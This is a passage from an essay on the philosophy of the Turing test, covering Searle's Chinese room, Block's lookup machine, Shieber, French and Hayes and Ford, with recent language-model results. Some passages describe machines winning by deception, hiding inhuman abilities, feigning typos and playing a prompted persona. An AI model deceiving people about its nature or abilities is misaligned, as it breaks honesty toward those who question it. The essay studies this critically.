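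On Moor's reading, passing is evidence of thought, so we can change our minds about a machine that passes. Suppose we later discover that a person was running it by remote control. The discovery outweighs the evidence from the test, and we withdraw the conclusion that the machine thinks. If passing were the definition of thinking, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong.

Defenders of the inductive view can also answer the worry that an unthinking machine might pass by luck, because the test can be repeated. Suppose such a machine has a 20% chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing five independent tests in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that enough long runs against different experts can make a lucky success as improbable as one likes. Repetition helps less against a trick that works on most judges. For example, if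 nearly all judges make allowances for a machine posing as a teenager writing in a second language, five passes are not much better evidence of thought than one.

### Dennett's quick probe

Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, made the bolder claim that any computer that passed an unrestricted test would be a thinker in every theoretically interesting sense. He also thought it very unlikely that any computer would ever pass, and said people underestimate the task "by orders of magnitude". According to *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a message to an early mailing list on AI, Dennett saw the test as a "conversation-stopper", strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic.

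To explain how a short test could be this strong, Dennett imagined a quick test for great cities. It checks whether a visitor, on a randomly chosen day, could hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers them all will almost certainly offer thousands of other things that nobody checked. Officials in a small town could cheat by renting a Rembrandt and hiring a chef, but only if they knew what was on the list.

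A question in the Turing test can sample a person's knowledge in the same way. In one of Dennett's examples, the interrogator tells the witness a joke about a genie who offers an Irishman two wishes. The Irishman asks for a pint of Guinness, and to his delight the glass refills itself as he drinks. When the genie asks for his second wish, he asks for another one. The interrogator then asks the witness to explain the story and say whether anything about it is funny or sad.

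To answer, the witness needs to know that a genie can grant almost anything, so the second wish is valuable. It also has to work out that a glass that never empties provides all the beer the man could drink, so a second glass is almost worthless to him. It helps to know the stereotype about Irishmen and drink, and that people who are enjoying themselves can miss the obvious. The interrogator can then change the story. If the glass didn't refill, the second wish would only be modest, and the joke would disappear. If the man had a thirsty friend with him, the wish would be kind. A witness that had memorised an explanation of the original joke would probably get these versions wrong.

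Dennett's argument depends on the questions being unexpected. He also used Winograd's sentence about the demonstrators, a kind of question that language models later learned to answer by comparing probabilities. A model today may have read the Guinness joke and Dennett's explanation of it in training, so the joke is probably a much weaker test now too, and an interrogator would need a new one.

Dennett defended the test by stressing how hard it would be, but he wrote before machines had passed it. A pass now means either that the machine thinks or that the version it passed was much easier than the one he had in mind. The second explanation is plausible for a conversation of five or 15 minutes with an ordinary judge, but becomes less plausible as the interrogators get more time and more skill.

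### How much a pass is worth

By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine thinks by the likelihood ratio, which can be roughly estimated for a single verdict from Jones and Bergen's 2024 results. If a thinking machine would be judged human as often as people were (67%), and the only alternative were a program like ELIZA (22%), one verdict of "human" would multiply the odds by about 3. If the alternative were instead an unthinking mimic that did as well as GPT-4 (54%), the factor would be about 1.2. We can use the first figure if we agree that ELIZA didn't think, but to use the second we would already have to know whether a system like GPT-4 thinks, which is the question in dispute.

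The interrogator can get stronger evidence by asking better questions. Suppose, for example, that a witness with common sense answers small talk acceptably 99% of the time, and one without it 98% of the time. Ten acceptable answers multiply the odds that the witness has common sense by only about 1.1. If the interrogator instead asks for explanations of new jokes, and the success rates are 95% with common sense and 50% without it, each good answer multiplies the odds by 1.9, and ten multiply them by about 600. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would then think the witness slightly more likely to lack common sense than to have it, while someone who started at even odds would be almost certain that the witness has it. This assumes the answers are independent evidence, so explanations of ten similar jokes would be weaker evidence than answers to ten questions on different subjects.

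The strength of the evidence also depends on what people built the machine to do. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Because nearly everyone has heard of the test, the post predicted that the first machines to pass would be ones designed to pass. If a system built to track rats passed without preparation, that would be much stronger evidence, since nobody would have given it tricks for fooling judges. Language models fall between these cases. Developers don't usually train them for the Turing test, but they train them on an enormous amount of human conversation, and the people who enter them in tests write prompts to make them seem human.

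Defenders of this view concede that a machine's failure proves little. Turing described as "very strong" the objection that machines might think in a way quite unlike ours, and noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. He answered that the objection need not trouble us if a machine does pass. Likelihood ratios show how a pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that only 5% of thinking machines could pass a severe test, because most think too differently from people to imitate one, and that 0.1% of unthinking machines could. A pass would multiply the odds of thought by 50, while a failure would reduce them by only about 5%.

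## The view that conversation cannot show understanding

Two philosophers described conversations that seem to give no evidence of thought once we know what produces them. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. A year later Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described in detail the kind of lookup machine that Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. Searle's argument applies to every computer program, while Block's applies to only one kind of machine, so one can accept either without the other.

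### Searle's Chinese room

Searle attacked what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but people assume that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

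Searle imagined carrying out the program himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by their shapes, and for choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the first batch contains the information about restaurants, the second a story and the third questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside the room can't tell from his answers that he understands only English.

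His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The man follows the program, so he has everything that a computer would have by running it.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A man could follow the rules of any other program in the same way, so no program is enough.

Searle's explanation was that a program has "syntax but no semantics". It sorts and rearranges symbols by their form (syntax), and nothing in that process gives them a meaning (semantics). A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" doesn't take the symbol to stand for the number four. It lacks intentionality, the property that makes a belief or a wish about something. Any meaning in its symbols comes from the people who write the program and read the output.

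Some critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, and said he understood English well, French less well and German worse still. But his argument needs only one clear case of no understanding, and he understood no Chinese.

Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that do. He said an artificial machine could think too if it had the same power as a brain to cause mental states. But he claimed that running a program doesn't provide this power, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The comparison works only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic, because a simulated calculator still produces correct sums that people can use like any others.

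### The replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system inside him can understand it either. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can freeze while the laptop keeps working. The memorised program might similarly be a second system that understands Chinese and shares the man's brain. Searle replied that the Chinese system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by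 "squoggle squoggle". Supporters of the systems reply deny this, so Searle's answer assumes what it has to prove, which is the fault he accused them of.

Picturing a man with a rule book also makes the system seem much simpler than it would have to be. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which would take a man doing one operation a second more than 6,000 years. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what a system like that would understand. Searle could answer that adding more meaningless steps doesn't give them meaning. The arithmetic doesn't refute him, but it makes it less obvious that the room as a whole understands nothing.

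In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle thought that making this reply meant conceding that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined the man inside the robot instead of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the robot's arms, but the man doesn't know this and still only follows rules.

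*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into the "symbol-grounding problem" in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can only get from one unknown symbol to another. Harnad concluded that at some point symbols must connect to something outside language. On this view, a robot might have the connection that Searle's room lacks, and a chatbot that can process photographs might have a little of it. But Searle's answer to the robot reply also applies to the chatbot, because it receives a photograph as more numbers.

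In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If this program doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one pipe connection for each connection between neurons. The system produces the right answers, but he thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. However, Searle didn't identify which physical properties give brains this power, so his view can't be used to check whether a particular machine has it.

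Like the pipes, a brain seen from close up doesn't look as if it understands anything. Block reports that the philosopher William Lycan raised this kind of objection to one of Block's thought experiments. Lycan argued that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that this had anything to do with experience. Block thought a different version of his example avoided the objection, but he agreed that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. He also disagreed with Searle's conclusion, because he thought some systems in which a person shuffles symbols are intelligent, depending on whether their internal states affect one another the way our mental states do.

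Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He therefore agreed with James Moor that behaviour can be evidence of a mind, but he thought we should give up the belief once we learn that a program produces the behaviour. In Moor's remote-control example, we have reason to give it up, because someone else's thinking explains the conversation. Finding a program may not give us the same reason, because the program could be how the machine understands, just as the firing of neurons is part of how people do.

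The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's wider target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, whatever they are made of. Functionalists have a reason, which their opponents lack, to think that the right program could understand. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates a similar disagreement with two accusations of faking. A boy can fake a cold, because a cold is a hidden infection and not just coughing. But it would be silly to accuse someone of faking fluent Italian after he has conversed in it perfectly for an hour. Opponents of the Turing test think intelligence is like the cold, while supporters think it is like fluent Italian.

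### Block's lookup machine

Block first removed the human judge from the test, because judges can be too gullible or can be prejudiced against an intelligent machine with an unusual style. He then considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. A single unintelligent machine with that capacity would refute the claim.

His machine is for conversations of up to an hour. There is only a limited number of things that two people can type in that time. A large team of programmers goes through all the possible transcripts and keeps those in which the second speaker's contributions make sense. To make the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have typed. The machine then works as follows:

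1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored transcripts that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the transcripts that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun in advance and deserves the credit. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other. The man seems brilliant until someone notices that he is copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so that the two are playing each other.

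Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could respond identically in every possible situation even if only one of them is intelligent. Block didn't think an intelligent system has to work as we do. If friendly Martians with very different minds joined in our science and made films we enjoyed, he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claimed only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking up every response, doesn't count as intelligent.

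If the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, no programmer would deserve credit for the puns. Block thought the machine would still be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. He admitted that he couldn't define the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks.

### The size of the table

The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a transcript uses only the 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible transcripts of 1,000 characters. Nearly all are gibberish. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which suggests that about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the transcripts, or 10³⁰¹, are ordinary English.

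| Characters in transcript | All possible transcripts | Sensible transcripts (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10¹⁴³ | 10³⁰ |
| 266 | 10³⁸¹ | 10⁸⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁴³¹ | 10³⁰¹ |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one whole transcript, the atoms would run out once transcripts reached 266 characters, or about 50 words. At 1,000 characters, each atom would have to store about 10²²¹ transcripts.

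Block also described a smaller version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, always in ordinary English, the tree has about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵¹, branches. That is still far too many to store. The interrogator could also type nonsense, and a tree with a reply to any 500 characters would need about 10⁷¹⁶ branches.

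Block made a similar estimate of about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, pointing this out would be enough to refute the definition.

He also suggested ways of making the machine smaller, such as limiting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. This doesn't help much, since there are still about 10²⁹³ possible sequences of 100 words from that list. More realistically, a machine could combine a small tree with tricks like ELIZA's and aim only to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads questions. He accepted that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

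*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that separates such tables from other systems. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the score is log₂ m ÷ (m × b), which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its score would be practically zero however good its conversation. Computing the score requires knowing how much the machine stores, so the proposal is a form of psychologism too.

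### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing the Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a pass can still rule out machines like Block's with near certainty, assuming only that the machine fits inside the universe.

He compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by putting unpredictable questions to a prover. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier can't check this directly, so she secretly picks one of the networks at random, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks the prover which one she started with. A prover with enough computing power can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are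 the same, the new drawing matches both and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore has a one-in-two chance of surviving one round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20.

Repeated questioning makes a lucky pass in the Turing test improbable in the same way. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. If an interrogator tries 100 of these at random, the machine has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 well. If the interrogator tries 1,000, its chance of handling more than 750 well is at most about 1 in 10²⁷. A good enough result is therefore strong evidence of how the machine would respond to lines of questioning that the interrogator didn't try.

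A lookup machine needs stored replies for all of those other conversations too, because its builders can't know which one will take place. Physicists have estimated that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber allows 10²⁰⁰ bits and calculates that a lookup machine would still run out of room after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. Even if the universe could store 1,000 orders of magnitude more than he allows, the machine would run out of room after about 800 words.

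Reaching Shieber's limit takes longer in a typed test. At 40 words a minute, an interrogator needs three and a half minutes just to type 140 words. Many five-minute games would therefore end before reaching the limit, but most 15-minute games would probably reach it.

A machine of feasible size that keeps passing the Turing test must produce its replies from something much smaller than a list of conversations, in effect a compressed form of them. For example, a language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but would have to cope with any of about 10³⁰¹ sensible transcripts of 1,000 characters.

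This reasoning depends on interrogators asking questions that the builders couldn't predict. Shieber warns that a demonstration can look convincing to onlookers if the questioner sticks to topics the program handles well. Ordinary judges may do this unintentionally, since many start with the same small talk. Block's suggested combination of a small tree and ELIZA's tricks might do well against such judges, although it would fail on most of the questions they could have asked.

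Shieber's case for the test comes down to two premises:

1. If a machine passes enough rounds of a test at least a minute long, it can almost certainly respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, without having memorised the replies.
2. Anything that can do this is intelligent.

Block would still reject the second premise. He had considered a similar proposal, which required the capacity for sensible conversation but banned methods that grow exponentially with the conversation's length. He pointed out that this ban restricts how the machine works, so anyone who adds it has already accepted psychologism. He also thought the ban would rule out one unintelligent machine but leave others, such as a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It needs no enormous table, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thought this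 computer was arguably not intelligent, and said the same of one that simulated your neurons or your psychology.

These examples are less convincing than the lookup table, because a detailed simulation of someone's psychology is complex. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about simulating a person's psychology went too far. Shieber gives a better example of a small, unintelligent machine that passes, a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and relays each judge's messages to the other, so that the judges are actually questioning each other. To exclude it, the second premise must also require the machine to produce its own replies. Shieber claims only to have shown that Block's argument doesn't prove the test insufficient for intelligence, not that the test is sufficient.

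### Whether the arguments apply to language models

Language models don't work like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that isn't in their training data.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reaches the same conclusion by looking at how models handle unfamiliar questions. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. He discusses a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour names paired with the numerical codes computers use for colours. They then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired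 names and codes at random. The model might have seen the real codes in training, so they also systematically changed all the pairings while preserving the relations between the colours. The model scored 36% on these unfamiliar pairs. The scores are modest, but a stored list of codes and names would not explain them.

A sceptic might reply that a language model is a looser kind of lookup table, which finds the stored item most similar to the question. For example, a program that translates "kitten" as "chaton" could also translate "kitty", a word it has never seen, as "chaton" because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman answers that such a program represents features of its input and uses them to choose an output, so it does more than look things up. This is a weak requirement, since a program can match pairs of letters without knowing anything about cats. Yetman takes no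 position on whether language models understand, and Block's argument doesn't settle the matter, because he never claimed that everything except a lookup table is intelligent.

If Searle's argument works at all, it applies to language models, because he meant it to cover any program. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that the way these models achieve their fluency fatally undermines it. But a language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them using weights set in training. A man with enough time could do this by hand without knowing what the text was about, and the same would be true if a programmer had chosen the weights. Someone who rejects the argument needs a general reply that would have worked just as well in 1980, such as the systems reply.

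Recent philosophers have often asked the narrower question of whether a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't, because words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that an unavoidable ambiguity keeps models from connecting words with definite concepts. Earlier, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that nothing can learn meaning from text alone.

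The main opposing view starts from how people use names. Someone who has heard of Aristotle but believes only false things about him can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to the man. As Millière and Buckner explain, several philosophers think that language models inherit such connections from the people who wrote their training data. One of them, Emma Borg, argued in 2025 that these connections are enough to give the models' words meaning, although the models lack the "original intentionality" needed for conscious understanding. Searle could accept most of this, because the symbols he hands out of the room mean something to Chinese readers even though he doesn't understand them.

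Consciousness might not settle the question either. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, uses the example of copying hieroglyphs to argue that even a conscious language model wouldn't necessarily mean anything by its words. The man in Searle's room is conscious but doesn't understand the sentences he produces.

### What a pass can still show

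Block identified a real gap between behaviour and understanding, and Shieber accepts it. But the gap only slightly weakens the view that passing is evidence of understanding, because nobody can build a complete lookup table. To show that a pass by a real system is weak evidence, a critic would have to describe an unintelligent machine that would fit in a data centre and explain how it handles unexpected questions.

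Pointing out what is physically possible can't answer Searle's argument. Someone who is certain that no program is enough for understanding must give zero odds that a machine understands merely by running one. Passing the test can't raise those odds, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Someone who thinks Searle is probably right starts with low odds, which a demanding enough test could still raise considerably.

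## The view that the test measures likeness to people, not intelligence

Some critics of the Turing test leave aside what goes on inside a machine and object that an interrogator looking for differences between a machine and a person will find many that have nothing to do with intelligence. Turing knew that arithmetic was one of them, so he expected a machine to get some sums wrong on purpose. To pass, a machine that thinks in its own way would therefore have to hide some of what it does better than people, including its speed.

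Turing tried to keep irrelevant differences out of the game by using typed messages. He didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued that typed answers still reveal what kind of body a witness has and what kind of life it has led.

### French's subcognitive questions

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they certify a machine as able to fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail this test, because it is a test for flying like a seagull. French thought the Turing test was similarly a test for thinking like a human being. He accepted that any machine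 that passed would be intelligent, but thought that only something that had experienced the world as we do could pass.

His argument relies on what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in a group of people the day before the test, then see which witness's reaction times were closer to the group's average.

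The interrogator can ask for ratings of invented words. French's examples include "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and as the name of air-filled bags worn on the feet to walk on water. He also asked about "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it calls up words like "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also calls up "ugly", but it suits a teddy bear because it sounds like "cuddly" and, when a child says it, recalls the Ugly Duckling. A machine can't look these words up, and nobody could program in a reaction to every word an interrogator might invent.

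French proposed 50 to 100 such questions, because small differences add up. Suppose the human witness's answer to each question has a 60% chance of being closer to the group's average than the machine's answer. The interrogator would learn little from one question, but with 100 independent questions, the human would be closer on more than half of them in about 97% of tests.

Banning invented words wouldn't help the machine much, because the interrogator could still ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places. French rated them about 4 out of 10, but no definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them. French thought that questions about jokes, poetry and analogies draw on the same kind of experience, so no rule could exclude subcognitive questions and still leave a useful test. Enough questions would also reveal differences in body shape. A person with eyes on their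 knees would experience cycling, crawling and long trousers differently, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are.

### Learning the associations from text

French's argument assumes that a machine can acquire human associations only by living something like a human life. The computer scientist Peter Turney challenged this with a simple program that counted words on web pages. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine covering about 350 million pages, and took his questions from French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*. To rate radios as musical instruments, for example, he calculated:

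score = pages with "musical instruments" within ten words of "radios" ÷ pages with "radios"

For "Flugly", he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu" on pages that also contained a related word such as "teddy" or "glamorous". He then converted the scores to ratings from 1 to 10, using a rule he had fixed in advance.

| Question | Matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for a glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
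| "Flugly" for an accountant in a comedy film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 of 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 of 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 of 1,880 | 10 |

The order of the first three ratings matches French's own opinion, and people in an informal survey agreed with the order of the other three. Random ratings would get both orders right one time in 36. But some of the counts are tiny, and the single page for the actress was about a milk advertising campaign and matched because it contained the word "Fluid". The program also rated "Flugly" at only 2 as a name for the accountant, though French thought it was perfect. Turney showed that ordinary text contains some of the associations French had in mind, but not that a machine could get through 100 questions.

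French later conceded in *Dusting off the Turing test* (2012) that a machine with recordings of millions of people's experiences might build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass. He also described an experiment in which you put your palms together with your fingers spread, fold the two middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, and try to separate each of the other pairs of fingertips. The ring fingers won't separate. A machine without hands can't try this, but French expected somebody to describe the result online. He published it himself later that year in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, but still predicted there that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because interrogators could always find another question of this kind.

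Language models are a much better test of Turney's idea than his word counts, because they learn from far more text and can respond to words they have never seen. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found that language models can invent words whose sound suggests their meaning, and that speakers of various languages could partly understand these words. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) describes earlier work by Trott, in which GPT-4's ratings of how far English words sound like what they mean correlated moderately with people's. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025), the best correlation between a model's judgements and people's was 0.579, so they shared about a third of their variation. Larger models didn't always do better. In *The truth is no diaper* (2025), models' associations to emotional words were less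 original than people's.

These models have therefore learnt some of the associations without living a human life, but none of these studies ran French's test. A correlation of 0.579 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's ratings match the group's average, since people disagree about invented words.

French's scoring rule could even favour a machine. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the group's average by 2 points, and a machine's by only 1. Over 50 questions, the machine would almost always come out closer to the average, and the interrogator would take it for the human. An interrogator who knew this could look for answers that are suspiciously average. The machine would then have to make some of its ratings more unusual, much as Turing's machine has to get some sums wrong on purpose.

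A good experiment would use words and physical tasks invented after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't have read the answers. The researchers would collect ratings from a large group of people and check whether interrogators could tell the model's answers from those of individuals outside the group. If they couldn't, French would be wrong that a machine needs a human life to pass. If they could, but only with questions like the one about fingers, he would be right about the body but wrong about words like "Flugly". Neither result would affect his claim, which Turney agreed with, that the test rewards human associations, however the machine acquires them.

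### Hayes and Ford on looking for nothing

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought the test was badly designed as an experiment and worse as a goal. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they compare it to designing an experiment to show that there is no difference, a mistake psychology students learn to avoid. If the interrogator finds no difference, either there was nothing relevant to find or the interrogator didn't ask the right questions, and the result isn't enough to tell which.

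They illustrate this with the game between a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tended to distinguish colours such as crimson and scarlet, where men would just say "red". A judge who knew this could catch a man whom other judges would miss. Researchers might discover more such differences at any time, so a player who passes the test could later fail it.

Playing more games solves only part of this problem, because a large experiment can show that a particular group of judges detected very little, but not what better judges would have detected. Some passes also aren't null results. In UC San Diego's account of its tests, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They noticed a difference between the witnesses but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

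Hayes and Ford's other main complaint is that the game rewards concealment. To win a three-party game, a machine has to make its human rival look like the machine. It must hide any inhuman talents and keep track of the impression it is making. They mention a Loebner Prize winner that deliberately mistyped words and corrected them at human typing speed. They wrote that success would produce "an artificial con artist". Meanwhile, people dismissed useful programs as failures because they worked only in the field they were built for, a limit nobody would hold against most other machines.

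Like French, they drew an analogy with flight. Early inventors put beaks and feathers on their machines because birds were the only example they had. Progress came when engineers such as the Wright brothers stopped copying birds and worked on lift, power and control separately. The analogy fits the history of AI less well now than it did in 1995, because pretraining, a kind of imitation, has since produced very capable systems.

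### Proudfoot on the interrogator's response

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks the interrogator's reaction is central to what Turing meant by intelligence. Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances* that most people take the test to be about the machine's behaviour. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022), Proudfoot starts instead from a 1948 report by Turing, which ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have little temptation to see intelligence in it.

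On Proudfoot's reading, Turing's criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes lookup tables too big for anyone to build. Some philosophers think colours work in a similar way, so that being red means looking red to normal people in normal conditions. They call such concepts response-dependent.

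Proudfoot argues that this explains the odd design of the game. If Turing had only wanted to measure a machine's abilities, he could have set it tasks without a hidden human rival or any deception. But he knew people easily see life in machines. In 1948 he described playing chess against a "paper machine", a person mechanically following written rules, as feeling like pitting one's wits against something alive. Because the interrogator questions two hidden witnesses, this tendency should affect the judgment of both equally.

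Peter Millican instead reads the 1948 passage as a warning against prejudice in our judgements of intelligence. Shlomo Danziger thinks that what mattered to Turing was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing doesn't mention prejudice in the 1948 section, and that he called it absurd to settle by opinion poll whether machines can think.

Even if Proudfoot is right about Turing, the test may not measure the response the criterion requires. The criterion is whether a machine appears intelligent, but the interrogator has to say which witness is human, and a witness can seem intelligent without seeming human. The Shakespeare expert at the first Loebner contest, for example, seemed to one judge too knowledgeable to be human. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) leans towards treating intelligence as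 response-dependent, but accepts Hayes and Ford's objections to using the game to test for it.

### Failing the intelligent and passing the limited

A test of likeness to people can wrongly fail an intelligent machine that is unlike us, or pass a limited one because it resembles us.

French imagined a machine that announces it is a computer, asks not to be questioned about falling off bicycles, and offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis. However well it discussed them, it would fail the test because it had admitted to being a computer. The UC San Diego study provides a real case of a capable system scoring badly. Interrogators picked GPT-4o, a modern language model given no instructions to play a character, as the human in 21% of games, and ELIZA in 23%. GPT-4o could write programs and translate between languages, while ELIZA could only rearrange its user's sentences, so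 these scores don't rank the two by general intelligence.

Eugene Goostman is the standard example of a limited program that did well by seeming human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, puts GPT-4.5 in the same tradition, because it did well after researchers told it to play a slangy, introverted young person. Without such instructions, the same model's win rate fell from 73% to 36%. Benjamin Bergen, who helped run the tests, says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". But GPT-4.5 had to follow the instructions and keep up the character under questioning. ELIZA couldn't have done that, so the win rate also depends partly on ability.

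Defenders of the test answer that Turing offered it only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so intelligent machines that fail don't refute him. Suppose that 50 of 100 machines are intelligent, and that ten of those and one of the others pass. The test misses 40 intelligent machines, but about 91% of the machines that pass are intelligent. If ten unintelligent machines pass instead of one, because they have learned to play a character, the figure drops to 50%. That is the same as the share of intelligent machines in the whole group, so passing is no evidence of intelligence. The defence therefore works only if unintelligent machines rarely pass. It also doesn't address Hayes and Ford's complaint about the test as a goal, since researchers trying to build a machine that passes would still put effort into typing errors.

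Interrogators can catch limited machines by asking harder questions, but it matters what those questions test. Asking about ring fingers mostly excludes machines without hands, whereas an unfamiliar problem is more likely to expose a machine that can't reason. French thought nobody could completely separate the two kinds of question, because even analogies draw on human associations. Interrogators could roughly check each question by trying it on people from a very different culture. If those people do badly, the question probably depends more on a shared way of life than on intelligence.

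## The view that predicting dialogue well requires a model of the world

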